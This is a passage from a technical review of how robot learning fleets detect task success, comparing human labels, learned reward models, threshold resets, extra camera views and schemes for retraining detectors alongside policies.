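Human labels led to the worst results in every column. On crumpled shorts, the policy performed worse at the end than at the start. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how little information one label provides about a long episode. Flattening crumpled shorts takes about three minutes, and a single "failure" label at the end doesn't show which movement caused the failure. They argue that the loop then reinforced flawed behavior.

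This explanation is plausible, although a drop from four successes to two in 12 trials could easily be chance. The lack of improvement across all three tests is stronger evidence. No learned detector was involved, so detector error can't explain the results. If a fleet that used a learned detector had produced the same numbers, an operator might reasonably have blamed the detector.

SARM2 supplied a score at every time step, and SPIRAL combines these scores with a reward for the outcome of the whole episode, so the policy had much more information to learn from. At least on a long task, a less accurate score at every step can be more useful than one correct label per episode. The result therefore doesn't mean that a reward model labels outcomes more accurately than people do.

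SARM2 also had to evaluate policies that were much better than the one that produced its annotated examples. That first policy folded flat shorts in 1 of 12 trials, and the last did so in all 12. Coverage shift could have made the reward model less accurate on the remaining failures, but the policies improved steadily over three rounds, which suggests that any such effect was too small to stop learning on these tasks.

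The study doesn't report enough to measure the effect more closely. Chen and colleagues tested how well their reward model, SARM2, classified recorded robot episodes. On a scale from −1 to 1, it scored 0.83 for folding shorts and 0.67 for cleaning the whiteboard. They gave one score per task rather than one per round, and the scores don't show precision. A late-round score would hardly have mattered for flat shorts, because almost any "success" verdict would have been right. It would have mattered more for crumpled shorts, where a third of the final trials still failed.

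### What people fix, and what they cost

Amin and colleagues relied on people throughout. Their method, RECAP, trained a large robot policy to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Each round works as follows:

1. The robots attempt the task, and people label each episode a success or a failure. In some episodes, a person also takes over to correct the robot.
2. A value model learns from all the episodes collected so far to predict how much time remains until success.
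3. The training program uses the value model to mark each action as better or worse than expected.
4. The policy learns from both kinds of action, with the mark as part of its input. When it runs on the robot, it always receives the "better" mark.

The reward is −1 for each time step, 0 at the end of a success and a large penalty at the end of a failure. A policy can improve by failing less often or by working faster. Raters judged several aspects of quality, such as how well the robot folded an item and where it put it. The team combined these judgments into one label to calculate the success rate.

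The researchers followed two tasks for two rounds. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots collected 300 episodes in each round without any human corrections. The success rate rose above 90% in the first round. The second round mostly increased speed, and successes per hour ended 50% higher than at the start. A separate, stricter test counted a shirt as a success only if its collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 episodes, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

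Box assembly improved less evenly. Each round added 600 episodes without corrections and 360 with them. The success rate rose in both rounds, but successes per hour fell in the first and then doubled in the second. Attempts must have taken longer in the first round. Amin and colleagues say that such a long task needs more data before it improves much. An operator who tracked only finished boxes could have wrongly blamed the labels for the first round's drop.

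Human labels remove detector drift because they replace the detector's success judgments. Raters can judge a finished box without relying on what earlier policies' boxes looked like, so retraining the policy doesn't change how they judge a given result, as long as they keep to the same standard. RECAP's value model, which is used to identify actions that look better than expected, could still drift, but new human labels correct it in every round.

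Human labeling doesn't remove every error. A rater who watches a recording has the same view as a detector, so a cube held just below the tray rim can fool both. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* reports that some sock-folding attempts were hard to label even by hand. One common failure was a sock folded twice in a Z shape, which is difficult to recognize without depth information. If a policy produces more of these cases as it improves, human errors could become more common too. Having raters inspect the real object would help, but it takes more time than watching a video.

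RECAP also relies on the assumption that human corrections are good, marking every one as better than expected whatever the value model predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the robot. A clumsy correction therefore enters the training data as a good example.

The main cost of human labeling is time. An attempt at folding a T-shirt can last up to 200 seconds and an attempt at assembling a box up to 600. If every attempt used its full time and someone watched it all, one round would take:

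- 300 × 200 seconds = about 17 hours for the laundry
- 960 × 600 seconds = 160 hours for the boxes

Real labeling should be much faster, since many attempts end early and a rater can often judge the result from the last few seconds. But the work has to be repeated every round and grows with the fleet. By comparison, Chen and colleagues had people annotate about 100 episodes once for three rounds of training. Amin and colleagues list their dependence on people for labels, corrections and resets as a limitation.

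### Other reasons improvement stops

A plateau can have many causes besides detector drift, and these studies contain evidence for several.

A policy's own successes may contain little that is new, because keeping only successful episodes produces more examples of what the robot already does well. In the tape-hanging task, a policy trained on 20 human demonstrations succeeded 44% of the time. Adding 40 of the robot's own successes raised this to 55%, but with 320 successes it fell back below 50%. Adding 30 more human demonstrations instead, for a total of 50, raised the success rate to 80%.

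The experimenters also tried to collect data where the policy was weak. They recorded the starting positions of failed attempts and let the robot try again from nearby. Training on its successes there helped no more than training on successes from random positions. Human demonstrations from the same places helped more than an equal number from random ones, probably because the robot succeeded mainly in the easier cases, while people could show it how to handle the hard ones.

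Robot data was more useful when it came from new conditions. The team added 50 successful robot attempts from outside the usual starting area to the 50 tape-hanging demonstrations. Success rose from 80% to 90% in the usual area and from 13% to 23% outside it. When the added attempts used a different roll of tape instead, success with that roll rose from 27% to 51%. These results support the idea that lack of variety caused some of the plateaus. But giving more weight to unusual moments in the existing data had mixed results, so lack of variety probably isn't the whole explanation.

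Some tasks also contain one hard step that limits overall success. In the simulated square-nut task, the policy became better at moving the nut while its overall success fell. In the fourth round, it moved the nut in 94.5% of trials but placed it on the peg in only 35%. The researchers suggest that small differences in the robot's movements built up over several rounds and made the final insertion harder. Correct labels can't prevent this, because an awkward insertion that happens to work still counts as a success.

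The learning method can limit improvement even when the labels and episodes are good. Amin and colleagues tried two other training methods on the same laundry data that had produced their best policy. One imitated actions more strongly when the value model rated them higher, and the other was a version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Both produced little or no improvement over the policy from before the robot practice. A team that had tried only one of these methods might have wrongly blamed the data or the labels.

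Differences in method may also explain why the studies disagree about the value of robot practice. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* found that a few more human demonstrations usually helped more than even ten times as much robot data. But in a simulated version of the block-pushing task, Ghasemipour and colleagues raised success from 45% to 75% by adding 10% more robot time for practice. Eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

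The first study trained small policies from scratch, with as few as two demonstrations, mostly by copying successes. The second started with a pretrained model and a large set of demonstrations, and used a reward for every step. Extra demonstrations probably help a policy more when it has seen only a few. Reinforcement learning can also use information from failed attempts, which copying successes discards. However, in the first study, an offline reinforcement learning method that included failures did no better than copying successes. Including failures is therefore not enough by itself, and the amount of data or the pretraining may matter more.

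Finally, the robot's surroundings can change while the policy and the success check stay the same. The same team trained a policy on 200 demonstrations to hang an oven mitt on a hook, then ran it 600 times without retraining. A simple color check could recognize success. The success rate fell substantially over several hundred attempts in a day, then returned to its original level after the mitt had rested for several hours. The team suspects that repeated handling had slightly deformed the mitt. If an operator had retrained a fleet's policy during that day, they could easily have blamed the drop on the new policy or the detector instead of the mitt.

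## What to change in the detector: new examples, thresholds and camera views

If the success detector turns out to be the problem, the operator can train it on new examples, adjust its threshold or give it another camera view. New examples take the most work because the useful ones are hard to find.

### Which episodes are worth labeling

A detector learns most from episodes that it gets wrong or nearly gets wrong. These include:

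- Recent failures that the detector accepted. They may already be in the policy's training data, and they show what the current policy's mistakes look like.
- Near misses, paired with narrow successes. A peg that is almost seated and one that is fully seated differ only in the detail that decides the outcome.
- The right action on the wrong object or in the wrong place. The motion looks correct, so the detector has to compare the result with the instruction.
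- Successes reached by a new strategy, which a detector trained on older successes may reject.

The detector needs separate examples of wrong placements. Liang and colleagues tested whether models detected when a robot lost progress on its task. General vision-language models reported a loss much more often after a drop than at other moments, but barely more often after the robot put an object in the wrong place. Models built to evaluate robots did better, but none detected more than half of the wrong placements.

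Training a detector on some setbacks doesn't seem to teach it to recognize all the others. VLAC-Cut, a reward model trained on failures, setbacks and recoveries, was the best of the specialized single-camera models at recognizing lost progress overall, but it caught few of the cases in which the robot achieved part of the task and then undid it.

A random sample from a good policy contains few useful failures. In the tray experiment by Guan and colleagues, the trained policies made 10,000 attempts, and the detector accepted 86 in which the robot hovered with the cube still in the gripper. A random sample of 100 attempts would have a 42% chance of containing none of these, and finding 50 would take about 5,800 labels. Labeling only accepted attempts hardly helps, because the policies succeeded 97% of the time and nearly all accepted attempts were real successes.

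Successes that the detector missed are much easier to find than failures it accepted. In the hypothetical fleet with a success rate of 0.9, a recall of 0.95 and a false acceptance rate of 0.10, the detector rejects 1,350 of 10,000 episodes, and 450 of those are successes. A person who reviews 100 rejected episodes would find about 33 mistakes, compared with about one in 100 accepted episodes. An operator worried about new strategies should therefore start with the rejected episodes.

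### Treating the policy's own episodes as failures

The easiest labels to collect need no rater. VICE, the 2018 method by Fu and colleagues, trains the classifier on success examples that a person supplies in advance and labels everything the policy does as a failure. Early in training, nearly all of these failure labels are correct. They also help keep the policy from exploiting the classifier, because any situation the classifier mistakes for success becomes a negative example.

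The labels get worse as the policy improves. Suppose an ordinary detector trains on equal numbers of final images from the success examples and from the policy's episodes. If a share s of those episodes succeed and their final images look just like the examples, then each success image labeled "success" has s counterparts labeled "failure". The best score the detector can learn for such an image is:

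score = 1 / (1 + s)

A real success scores 0.83 when the policy succeeds 20% of the time but only 0.53 when it succeeds 90% of the time. With four policy images for every example, the 0.53 drops to 0.22, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject every real success. If none of the examples resemble a success reached by a new strategy, the detector learns to score that success near zero, however well the strategy works.

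VICE has some protection against this. According to Singh and colleagues, its classifier has the form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here s is the situation (not the success rate), a is the action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes that action. The reward comes from f, which in theory converges to the logarithm of the probability of success. An ordinary success detector trained on the same labels does not correct for π(a | s). VICE also needs many examples, typically around 50,000 for tasks that use images.

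### Asking a person about selected episodes

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples to 80 per task on a real robot by adding occasional questions to a person. At fixed intervals, the program picks one image from those recorded since the last question:

k = arg max_t log p(success | s_t)

The program shows the person the image that the classifier scores as most likely to be a success, and the person says whether it is one. The team also tried a standard approach, asking about the images where the classifier was least certain, but it worked poorly. They wanted to remove false successes that the policy could exploit, and those have high scores.

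The table shows success rates over 10 trials for each method. The plain classifier trained once, on examples collected in advance.

| Task | Questions asked | Plain classifier | Questions only | Policy data as failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

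In the combined method, the image already counts as a failure, so only a "yes" changes the training data, by adding the image to the success examples. The questions therefore correct some of the mislabeled successes. However, this rule would never select a low-scoring success for a question, so it could still miss a new strategy.

These policies learned from scratch in one and a half to four hours, so the results are weak evidence about a fleet whose policy already works. In such a fleet, the highest-scoring episode is almost certainly a real success, and asking a person to label it would add little information. It might be better to ask about episodes that the detector judges differently from two camera views. Suppose that, from a second view, it rejected all 86 hovers it had accepted in the tray experiment, along with 5% of the 9,700 successes. A person would have to review 571 attempts,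 and 15% of them would be hovers that the detector had missed. These rejection rates are assumed, not measured. Guan and colleagues list how to choose episodes to label efficiently as an open question.

### Staging failures and relabeling successes

An operator can also produce the difficult failures on purpose. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, trained a robot to insert pegs, memory modules and two parts of a data center tray. Before training the policy, a person steered the robot by remote control and held down a button whenever the image showed a success. The person deliberately recorded "hard negatives", failures that look like successes:

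- parts that were only partly inserted
- parts that sat unevenly
- memory modules touching the wrong slot
- other small misalignments near the goal

Each task's classifier was trained on about 3,000 negative and 1,500 positive images and then frozen. The final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of test runs on the kind of contact-heavy tasks where general-purpose detectors perform close to chance. Johannsmeier and Narang credit the hard negatives with reducing false successes, but they didn't train a classifier without them for comparison. The robot also had wrist cameras, and a person often stepped in to correct it, so the contribution of the hard negatives is unknown.

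Staged examples only cover failures that someone has thought of, which is why the original tray test missed low hovers. An operator can reduce this risk by varying one quantity, such as the height of a cube or the depth of a peg, in small steps across the boundary between failure and success. Staging new examples after watching recent failures would also help, since a set recorded before training can't include mistakes that the policy develops later.

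Relabeling turns successful episodes into negative examples without using a robot. Liang and colleagues describe two methods used to train the RoboReward models, which include the RoboReward-8B tested in *CriticHack*. One pairs a video with an instruction that it doesn't fulfill, so a successful "open the top drawer" becomes a failed "open the middle drawer". The other cuts off the end of a video, so that the model learns to give an unfinished task only partial credit.

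These negatives are easy to make, but a model learns only one distinction from each. Liang and colleagues point out that a model trained on changed instructions learns to match the video to the task as a whole, whereas in a real wrong placement the instruction stays the same and one detail of the scene is wrong. RoboReward-8B's negatives were evidently not enough to prevent the wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack*, although the model might have done worse without them.

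Cutting videos of successes short could suit the tray task. The gripper often hovers low just before releasing the cube, so a video cut at that moment would be a correctly labeled failure. But the detector might learn to recognize the abrupt ending instead of the held cube. Similarly, a model trained on failures created by disturbing a simulated robot can learn to recognize traces of the disturbance. The reward model ReWiND trains on successes played backward, which teaches it that progress can be lost, but a real dropped object doesn't look like a reversed video. RoboReward's training data also includes real failures, which contain subtle errors that synthetic ones often lack.

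### Keeping the old failures

A detector tuned only on recent episodes can lose its ability to reject older types of failure. Suppose a policy stopped dropping objects in round 2, and the operator retrains the detector using only episodes from round 5. These episodes contain no drops, so training doesn't penalize the detector for accepting one. If a worn gripper later causes drops again, the detector may label them successes.

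A team could measure forgetting directly by testing each refreshed detector on failures from earlier rounds. Some indirect evidence suggests that narrow training data is harmful. Guardian performed worse outside its developers' own data, and the detector that Zhang and colleagues trained on a single policy had low recall. Neither result involves a detector retrained over several rounds, so they don't show how quickly forgetting would happen.

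The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old and new data. Singh and colleagues drew their negative examples from all the data the robot had recorded since training began, which kept early failures in the training set. They didn't test whether this prevented forgetting. Drawing at random from a growing archive also dilutes the new examples. After ten rounds of equal size, only a tenth of the training data would come from the latest round, and very little of that would be accepted failures.

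A fixed share for each source avoids this. Johannsmeier and Narang trained their policy on batches that combined 128 samples from human demonstrations with 128 from the robot's own experience. A detector could train on a similar split between old and new episodes, with a minimum number from each known type of failure. The operator should also set aside some old failures for testing, and reject a retrained detector that starts to mark them as successes.

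Adding so many failures makes the detector's scores too low for the current policy, just as a rise in the success rate does. The operator therefore needs a random sample of current episodes to set the threshold, even if the training examples were carefully selected.

### When a new threshold is enough

A new threshold helps when the detector still ranks successes above failures but the old cutoff is in the wrong place. It can't change the ranking, so if failures and successes receive similar scores, any threshold that rejects most failures will also reject most successes.

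Guan and colleagues tested this in the eight simulated settings they used to study training on the detector's verdicts. They compared three safeguards:

- Resetting the threshold to the lowest value at which the detector accepted no more than 5% of the failure type it was most likely to miss, as measured on a fixed test set.
- Asking the detector whether the gripper was still holding the cube, and rejecting the attempt if it answered yes.
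- Showing the detector a second camera view after it had accepted the first, and keeping the attempt only if it accepted both.

The table gives the final success rates of policies trained on the detector's verdicts, averaged over five random seeds. Policies trained on true labels reached 97.0%. "Separation" is the chance that a success scores higher than a failure of the most often missed type, so a separation of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The reset threshold is in brackets, and the normal threshold is 0.5.

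| Detector, task and camera | Separation | No safeguard | Reset threshold | Gripper question | Second view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, stack, oblique | 0.988 | 85.6% | 97.0% (0.998) | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| 27B, tray, oblique | 0.980 | 84.6% | 95.4% (0.915) | 91.6% | 95.6% |
| 27B, stack, oblique | 0.970 | 87.0% | 97.6% (0.984) | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| 8B, stack, front | 0.940 | 91.4% | 72.8% (0.995) | 71.0% | 93.8% |
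| 8B, tray, oblique | 0.820 | 96.4% | 97.8% (0.993) | 96.4% | 97.4% |
| 27B, stack, front | 0.652 | 95.2% | 97.8% (0.967) | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| 8B, tray, front | 0.485 | 75.6% | 89.2% (0.993) | 84.4% | 94.0% |
| 27B, tray, front | not measured | 95.6% | 94.6% (0.223) | 97.2% | 97.4% |

In the three settings where the detector best separated successes from failures, resetting its threshold raised success by 10.6 to 11.4 points. An operator whose detector separates them this well could get most of the benefit of true labels without retraining the detector or buying a camera.

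For stacking with the 8B detector and the front camera, the same change lowered success from 91.4% to 72.8%. The new threshold of 0.995 kept only about a third of the successes in the test set. Training then lost many good examples, although it isn't clear how much of the harm came from having fewer examples and how much from which ones remained. This happened even though the separation of 0.940 looks good, so an operator should also check how many current successes a new threshold would keep. A second camera had to keep at least 75% of the test successes to be chosen, but the threshold rule had no such minimum.

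How well a threshold works also depends on the failures used to set it. With the 27B detector, the tray and the front camera, the only failures in the test set were high hovers, which score low. The rule therefore gave a threshold of 0.223, more lenient than the usual 0.5, and success fell by a point.

A new threshold sometimes helped even when the detector separated successes from failures poorly. With the 8B detector, the tray and the front camera, separation was no better than chance, yet resetting the threshold raised success from 75.6% to 89.2%. Separation on a small test set seems to predict training results only roughly.

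### What a second camera adds

The second camera view gave the most consistent results, with final success between 93.8% and 97.4%. It improved on the unprotected detector in seven settings and was 0.4 points lower in the eighth. But it wasn't always better than a new threshold. Even its seemingly large lead of 4.8 points in the 8B tray setting with the front camera has an interval from −0.6 to 10.2, which includes zero. Overall, the results didn't meet the standard Guan and colleagues had set in advance for counting each safeguard as a successful repair.

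Requiring both camera views to accept an attempt reduces false successes most when the views produce errors on different attempts. Suppose each view accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures. If their errors are independent, both views accept about 90% of successes and 1% of failures. If the same object blocks both views, the second may reject almost none of the failures that the first accepted. The second view can't recover successes that the first rejected, so it won't help with low recall on a new strategy.

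The detector has to check the second view whenever it accepts the first, so the number of extra checks grows as the policy improves. In the hypothetical fleet with a 0.9 success rate, it would check the second view in 86.5% of episodes.

A detector can also combine several camera views into a single judgment. Liang and colleagues found that five reward models with a separate input for each camera were better at recognizing when a robot gained or lost progress if they had several views instead of one. Even when the main view hid important evidence, these models did better with three cameras than with one good view. A sixth model, which received the views tiled into one picture, didn't improve.

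### When the picture lacks the evidence

Retraining can't teach a detector to separate a success from a failure if both produce the same picture. At best, the detector learns how often that picture shows a success, and more labels only make that estimate more accurate. In the tray experiment, the trained policies produced about 9,700 successes and 91 hovers below the rim. If the front camera's pictures of them were identical, a perfectly calibrated detector would score each one at about 0.99 and accept all 91 hovers.

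It is hard to judge by eye whether an image contains enough evidence. Guan and colleagues expected the low front camera to hide that a cube was behind the target, and the overhead camera to hide a hover. In the tray task, the 8B detector did accept every cube behind the tray from the front view, but the 27B detector rejected them all. The 27B detector also rejected the low hovers in the rim probe from the overhead view, possibly because the gripper was visible over the cube.

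Before buying a camera, an operator should show the same pictures to a person or a stronger detector. If either can tell the outcomes apart, new examples or a better model may be enough. If neither can, the operator should try another view. The choice of view matters, because the 27B detector accepted only 16 of the 160 low hovers from the side but did even worse from the oblique view than from the front.

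Other sensors can also supply missing evidence, but they miss some failures too. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot whose own check, based on joint data, had labeled every episode a success. In peg insertion, 159 of the 500 episodes had actually failed. A second detector that used only joint speeds caught 65% of the false successes in a held-out test and wrongly rejected 19% of the true ones. A simple detector that used the final camera image caught 94% and wrongly rejected 1%.

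At those rates, precision across all 500 episodes would rise from 0.68 to 0.83 with joint speeds and to 0.97 with the camera. When the robot passed a cube from one arm to the other, joint speeds alone caught 97% of false successes. Bedi treats the joint-speed results as an upper limit because the simulator had no sensor noise and some of the speed differences were only about one part in a thousand. Noise on a real robot would probably hide differences that small.

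## Retraining the detector and the policy together or apart

An operator who has new labels for a success detector must also decide when to start using the retrained detector. A new detector changes the policy's training because it changes which episodes enter the training set or which behavior earns a reward. Operators can choose among four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Data flow | Main advantage | Main risk |
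|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector | People label a starting set, and the operator trains the detector on it once. That detector judges every later round. | Every round faces the same standard | The detector goes stale as the policy changes |
| Refresh between rounds | The current policy records a batch of episodes. New labels for that batch update the detector, which then stays fixed while the policy trains. | The detector learns about recent failures | It needs new labels every round |
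| Continuous updates | New labels update the detector while its verdicts update the policy. | The delay between a new mistake and its correction is short | The policy trains toward a moving target |
| One network | The policy's own network also supplies the judgment, so training one can change the other. | It costs almost nothing extra | The policy and the judge share their errors |

### The case for each arrangement

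A frozen detector is the simplest to run, and it can work well. Policies improved a great deal with the steps-to-go judge that Ghasemipour and colleagues froze and with PAKT's frozen insertion classifiers. A frozen model can also be used on a different policy from the one that produced its training data. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model called eVTA₀ on 1,600 simulated episodes from one robot policy and used it to train a newer one. Success rose by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points across four groups of tasks.

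The drawback of freezing the detector is that its errors remain uncorrected in every round. Wan and colleagues point out that a single rare region of wrong scores can make a detector unusable as a reward.

Refreshing the detector between rounds lets the operator close such gaps while the policy still trains against one fixed detector at a time. The operator can also test the new detector before using it and reject it if necessary. *RoboCoEvo* shows how outdated sorting programs can limit a system that can correct only the failures they find. Qi and colleagues found that after one round of policy training, the old programs led to successful corrections for only 27% to 47% of failure states, depending on the benchmark. Revising the programs raised this to between 71% and 83%, though again on the episodes that had guided the revision.

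Updating the detector continuously makes sense when the policy changes quickly. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, false acceptances rose within 350 policy updates, so refreshing the detector only at the end of a long round could have been too late. But reinforcement learning estimates future reward from the detector's past verdicts, so those estimates lag behind each time the detector changes. A bad detector update also affects the policy right away, unless something blocks it first.

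### One network as policy and judge

Using the policy itself to detect success takes the least compute. Wan and colleagues describe methods that use signals a policy already computes, such as how uncertain it is about its next action. One of these methods, SAFE, needs no second large model. It trains a small predictor on the policy's internal representations, because these differ between successful and failed episodes.

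However, such signals measure how familiar a behavior is to the policy, not whether the task succeeded. A policy that repeatedly makes the same mistake can therefore give that mistake a high score. Suppose 60% of a policy's failures happen because its network mistakes a nearly seated peg for a seated one, and the same network accepts 90% of these failures and 5% of the others. Its false acceptance rate is then 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. A separate detector can also misjudge the peg, but it has no built-in tendency to fail on the same episodes as the policy.

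Retraining the policy also changes the internal representations that methods like SAFE use to predict failure, so the predictor may need retraining even if the robot's behavior hardly changes. SAFE's threshold is designed to limit how often the method flags a successful episode as a failure, but this limit holds only while new episodes resemble those used to set the threshold.

Wu and colleagues compared eVTA₀, a separate model that estimates the probability of success, with a critic. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic alongside the policy to estimate future reward. If the only reward is 1 for a success at the end, and the algorithm doesn't discount later rewards, the critic also estimates the probability of success. In a simulated test of 1,280 episodes, eVTA₀'s estimates were better than the critic's on all four measures. The policy trained with eVTA₀'s rewards improved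 steadily, while the one trained on success labels alone struggled and eventually got worse. But eVTA₀ also had more data, because it had already learned from 1,600 labeled episodes, whereas the critic had to learn during the test.

Ghasemipour and colleagues used a frozen copy of the policy's network as the success detector. This is a compromise, because later policy updates can't change the detector, but the detector and the policy may still share errors from their common training.

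### RLER: refreshing the reward model between rounds

Wu and colleagues tested refreshing the detector between rounds on a real robot, using a method called RL with Evolving Rewards (RLER). The method uses eVTA₀, which takes the instruction and the five most recent observations and outputs p, the probability that the episode will succeed.

Only the end of each episode has a label. To learn about earlier moments, eVTA₀ trains toward these targets:

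- At the last step, the target is the outcome: 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- At every earlier step, the target is the prediction for the next step, made by a slowly updated copy of eVTA₀.

Training passes an episode's outcome back to its earlier steps. The policy's reward at each step is p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of success, so the penalty equals the predicted probability of failure.

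The real-robot experiment had two rounds:

1. The robot recorded 50 episodes with the starting policy.
2. The team trained eVTA₀ on them and used its scores to train the policy.
3. The robot recorded 50 more episodes with the new policy.
4. The team updated eVTA₀ on these and trained the policy again.

For comparison, the team trained a fixed version of eVTA₀ once, on all 100 episodes, and then used it to train the starting policy. Both methods had the same amount of data and the same training budgets. The two tasks were picking a carrot off a moving conveyor and putting it on a plate, and placing one shuttlecock on top of another. Unfamiliar conditions included new positions, angles and colors.

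| Task and conditions | Starting policy | Fixed eVTA₀ | RLER, round 1 | RLER, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot, familiar | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Carrot, unfamiliar | 8 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Shuttlecock, familiar | 21 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Shuttlecock, unfamiliar | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

After two rounds, RLER beat the fixed model by 12 percentage points on the carrot task and 8 on the shuttlecock task. Under unfamiliar conditions, its leads were 20 and 15 points. However, each model had only 100 trials across both tasks. RLER succeeded in 85 and the fixed model in 75, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 21 points. Most of the lead on the carrot task came from one condition, with the carrot near the edge of the robot's reach, where RLER succeeded in all five trials and the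 fixed model in one.

We can learn little from this result about how a detector goes stale. The fixed model had already trained on the improved policy's episodes, so it was more up to date than a detector frozen before round 1. RLER also trained its policy in two stages, while the comparison trained its policy in one, which could explain some of the gain. A cleaner test would run both rounds of policy training but keep the round 1 reward model for the second.

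Another reason to update eVTA₀, unrelated to detector errors, is that the correct value of p in the middle of an episode depends on the policy. Suppose the robot has just grasped the carrot. If the old policy finishes the task from there 40% of the time and the new one 80%, the correct value of p has doubled, although the picture is the same. A verdict on a finished episode doesn't depend on the policy, because the carrot is either on the plate or it isn't. RLER's advantage may therefore not carry over to a detector that judges only the final outcome.

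Wu and colleagues don't say who or what supplied the outcome labels on the real robot. They also didn't measure eVTA₀'s accuracy in each round. They tested its scores in simulation, on 400 episodes per benchmark from the same policies that had produced its training data. Its mean squared error on one benchmark was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for a fine-tuned Robometer. This test shows eVTA₀'s accuracy only before the policy changes.

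The training recipe could make eVTA₀ a worse success detector because it can give a failed episode a final target above 0 if the episode resembles successful ones. This is reasonable for guiding a policy, since a near miss is better than a dropped object. But a cube held just above a tray would also count as a partial success, so an operator who thresholds the score might accept more of the failures that are hardest to detect.

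### EvoHIL: updating the classifier while the robot learns

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, describe a system that updates its success classifier continuously. A person supervises the robot, takes over when necessary and confirms when the task is complete. The classifier judges individual moments from the camera images, and the loop works like this:

1. The episode ends with a reward of 1 if the person confirms success, or if the classifier's score exceeds 0.95 on two consecutive frames.
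2. Only frames that the person confirmed become positive examples. All other frames become negative examples, even those on which the classifier itself ended the episode.
3. The program trains a candidate classifier on five negative examples for each positive one. A penalty discourages scores far from those of the original classifier.
4. The program tests the candidate on a held-out quarter of the labeled frames. The candidate passes if its balanced accuracy exceeds 0.92.
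5. After a pass, the program moves the weights of the classifier in use a tenth of the way toward the candidate's.

The last step is a slow average:

new weights = 0.9 × old weights + 0.1 × candidate weights

If every candidate had the same weights, the original classifier's share would fall below half after seven accepted updates. The policy's rewards therefore change gradually, but the system also corrects serious errors slowly.

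The test in step 4 is a good safeguard with two gaps. The program tests the candidate but deploys the weighted average, which could perform differently. The held-out frames may also come mostly from older conditions. If 80% of them do, a candidate that scores 0.97 on those frames but only 0.75 on the new ones would score about 0.93 overall, enough to pass. A fleet operator who copies this design should also require a minimum score on the latest round alone.

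Zhang and colleagues tracked the classifier on two tasks performed by a low-cost arm, and changed the scene twice during each training run. They measured its balanced accuracy against human confirmations. On the candy-pushing task, the updated classifier started near 95%, dropped after each change, and recovered to about 96% by the end, while the original, static classifier ended at about 46%. On a longer task, stowing a medicine box, the updated classifier fell to about 65% after one change and ended at about 91%, compared with 40% for the static one. Both static classifiers ended slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

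The updates also seem to have helped the policy. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of candy-pushing trials and 73% of medicine-box trials, compared with 70% and 47% without the updated classifier. Each figure comes from one selected policy, so differences between training runs could account for some of the gap.

EvoHIL is evidence that a classifier can recover from a change of scene, though each curve comes from a single run. The experiment doesn't test recovery from a change of policy. The policy was learning throughout, but the drops in agreement followed the scene changes, and no condition changed only the policy.

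The measure of agreement also favors the updated classifier, because the test frames came from the same growing collection as its training data and their labels followed the same rule. Accepting a frame counted as an error if the person hadn't confirmed a success. Therefore, 96% agreement doesn't mean that the classifier judged 96% of outcomes correctly.

Zhang and colleagues express the problem as a formula. For a given frame:

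P(confirmed) = q × P(success)

Here q is the chance that the person confirms a success that looks like this one. If q is the same for every kind of success, the classifier's scores will be too low, but successes will still tend to rank above failures. If q varies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the person confirms 90% of ordinary successes but only 30% of those with a new grasp. A frame that definitely shows a success with the new grasp has a target of 0.30. An unclear frame with the ordinary grasp and a 50% chance of success has a target of 0.45, so the classifier would learn to rank the unclear frame higher.

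The labeling rule also creates wrong labels when the classifier is accurate. If the classifier detects a success before the person reacts, it ends the episode, and the frame becomes a negative example. As the classifier improves, this should happen more often and lower its scores. It would then miss more successes, giving the person time to confirm them and provide positive examples again. The error may therefore limit itself, but only if someone keeps watching. A large fleet would need one observer for every few robots, or it would get far fewer confirmations.

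### When a detector learns from its own verdicts

EvoHIL's strict rule about positive examples prevents circular labels, which arise when a detector is trained on its own verdicts. Those verdicts are tempting to use as labels because every round produces thousands of them with no extra work.

Of the hypothetical fleet's 10,000 episodes, 5,000 are successes, 500 are look-alike failures and 4,500 are plain failures. The old detector accepts 95% of the successes, 90% of the look-alike failures and 5% of the plain failures. The operator trains a new detector on those verdicts as if they were correct. Suppose the new detector can tell the three kinds of episode apart and gives each kind the label that the old detector gave to most episodes of that kind.

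| Kind of episode | Number | Labeled a success by the old detector | Accepted by the new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 5,000 | 4,750 | 5,000 |
| Look-alike failure | 500 | 450 | 500 |
| Plain failure | 4,500 | 225 | 0 |

The new detector's recall has risen from 0.95 to 1, and its false acceptance rate has fallen from 0.135 to 0.10. Training on many examples has averaged out the old detector's scattered errors. But the old detector's consistent errors are now permanent, because the new detector accepts every look-alike.

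A held-out test doesn't reveal this if its labels also come from the old detector. The new detector's balanced accuracy against those labels is about 0.95, so it would pass EvoHIL's threshold of 0.92. The policy then trains on the new detector's verdicts, which no longer select against look-alikes.

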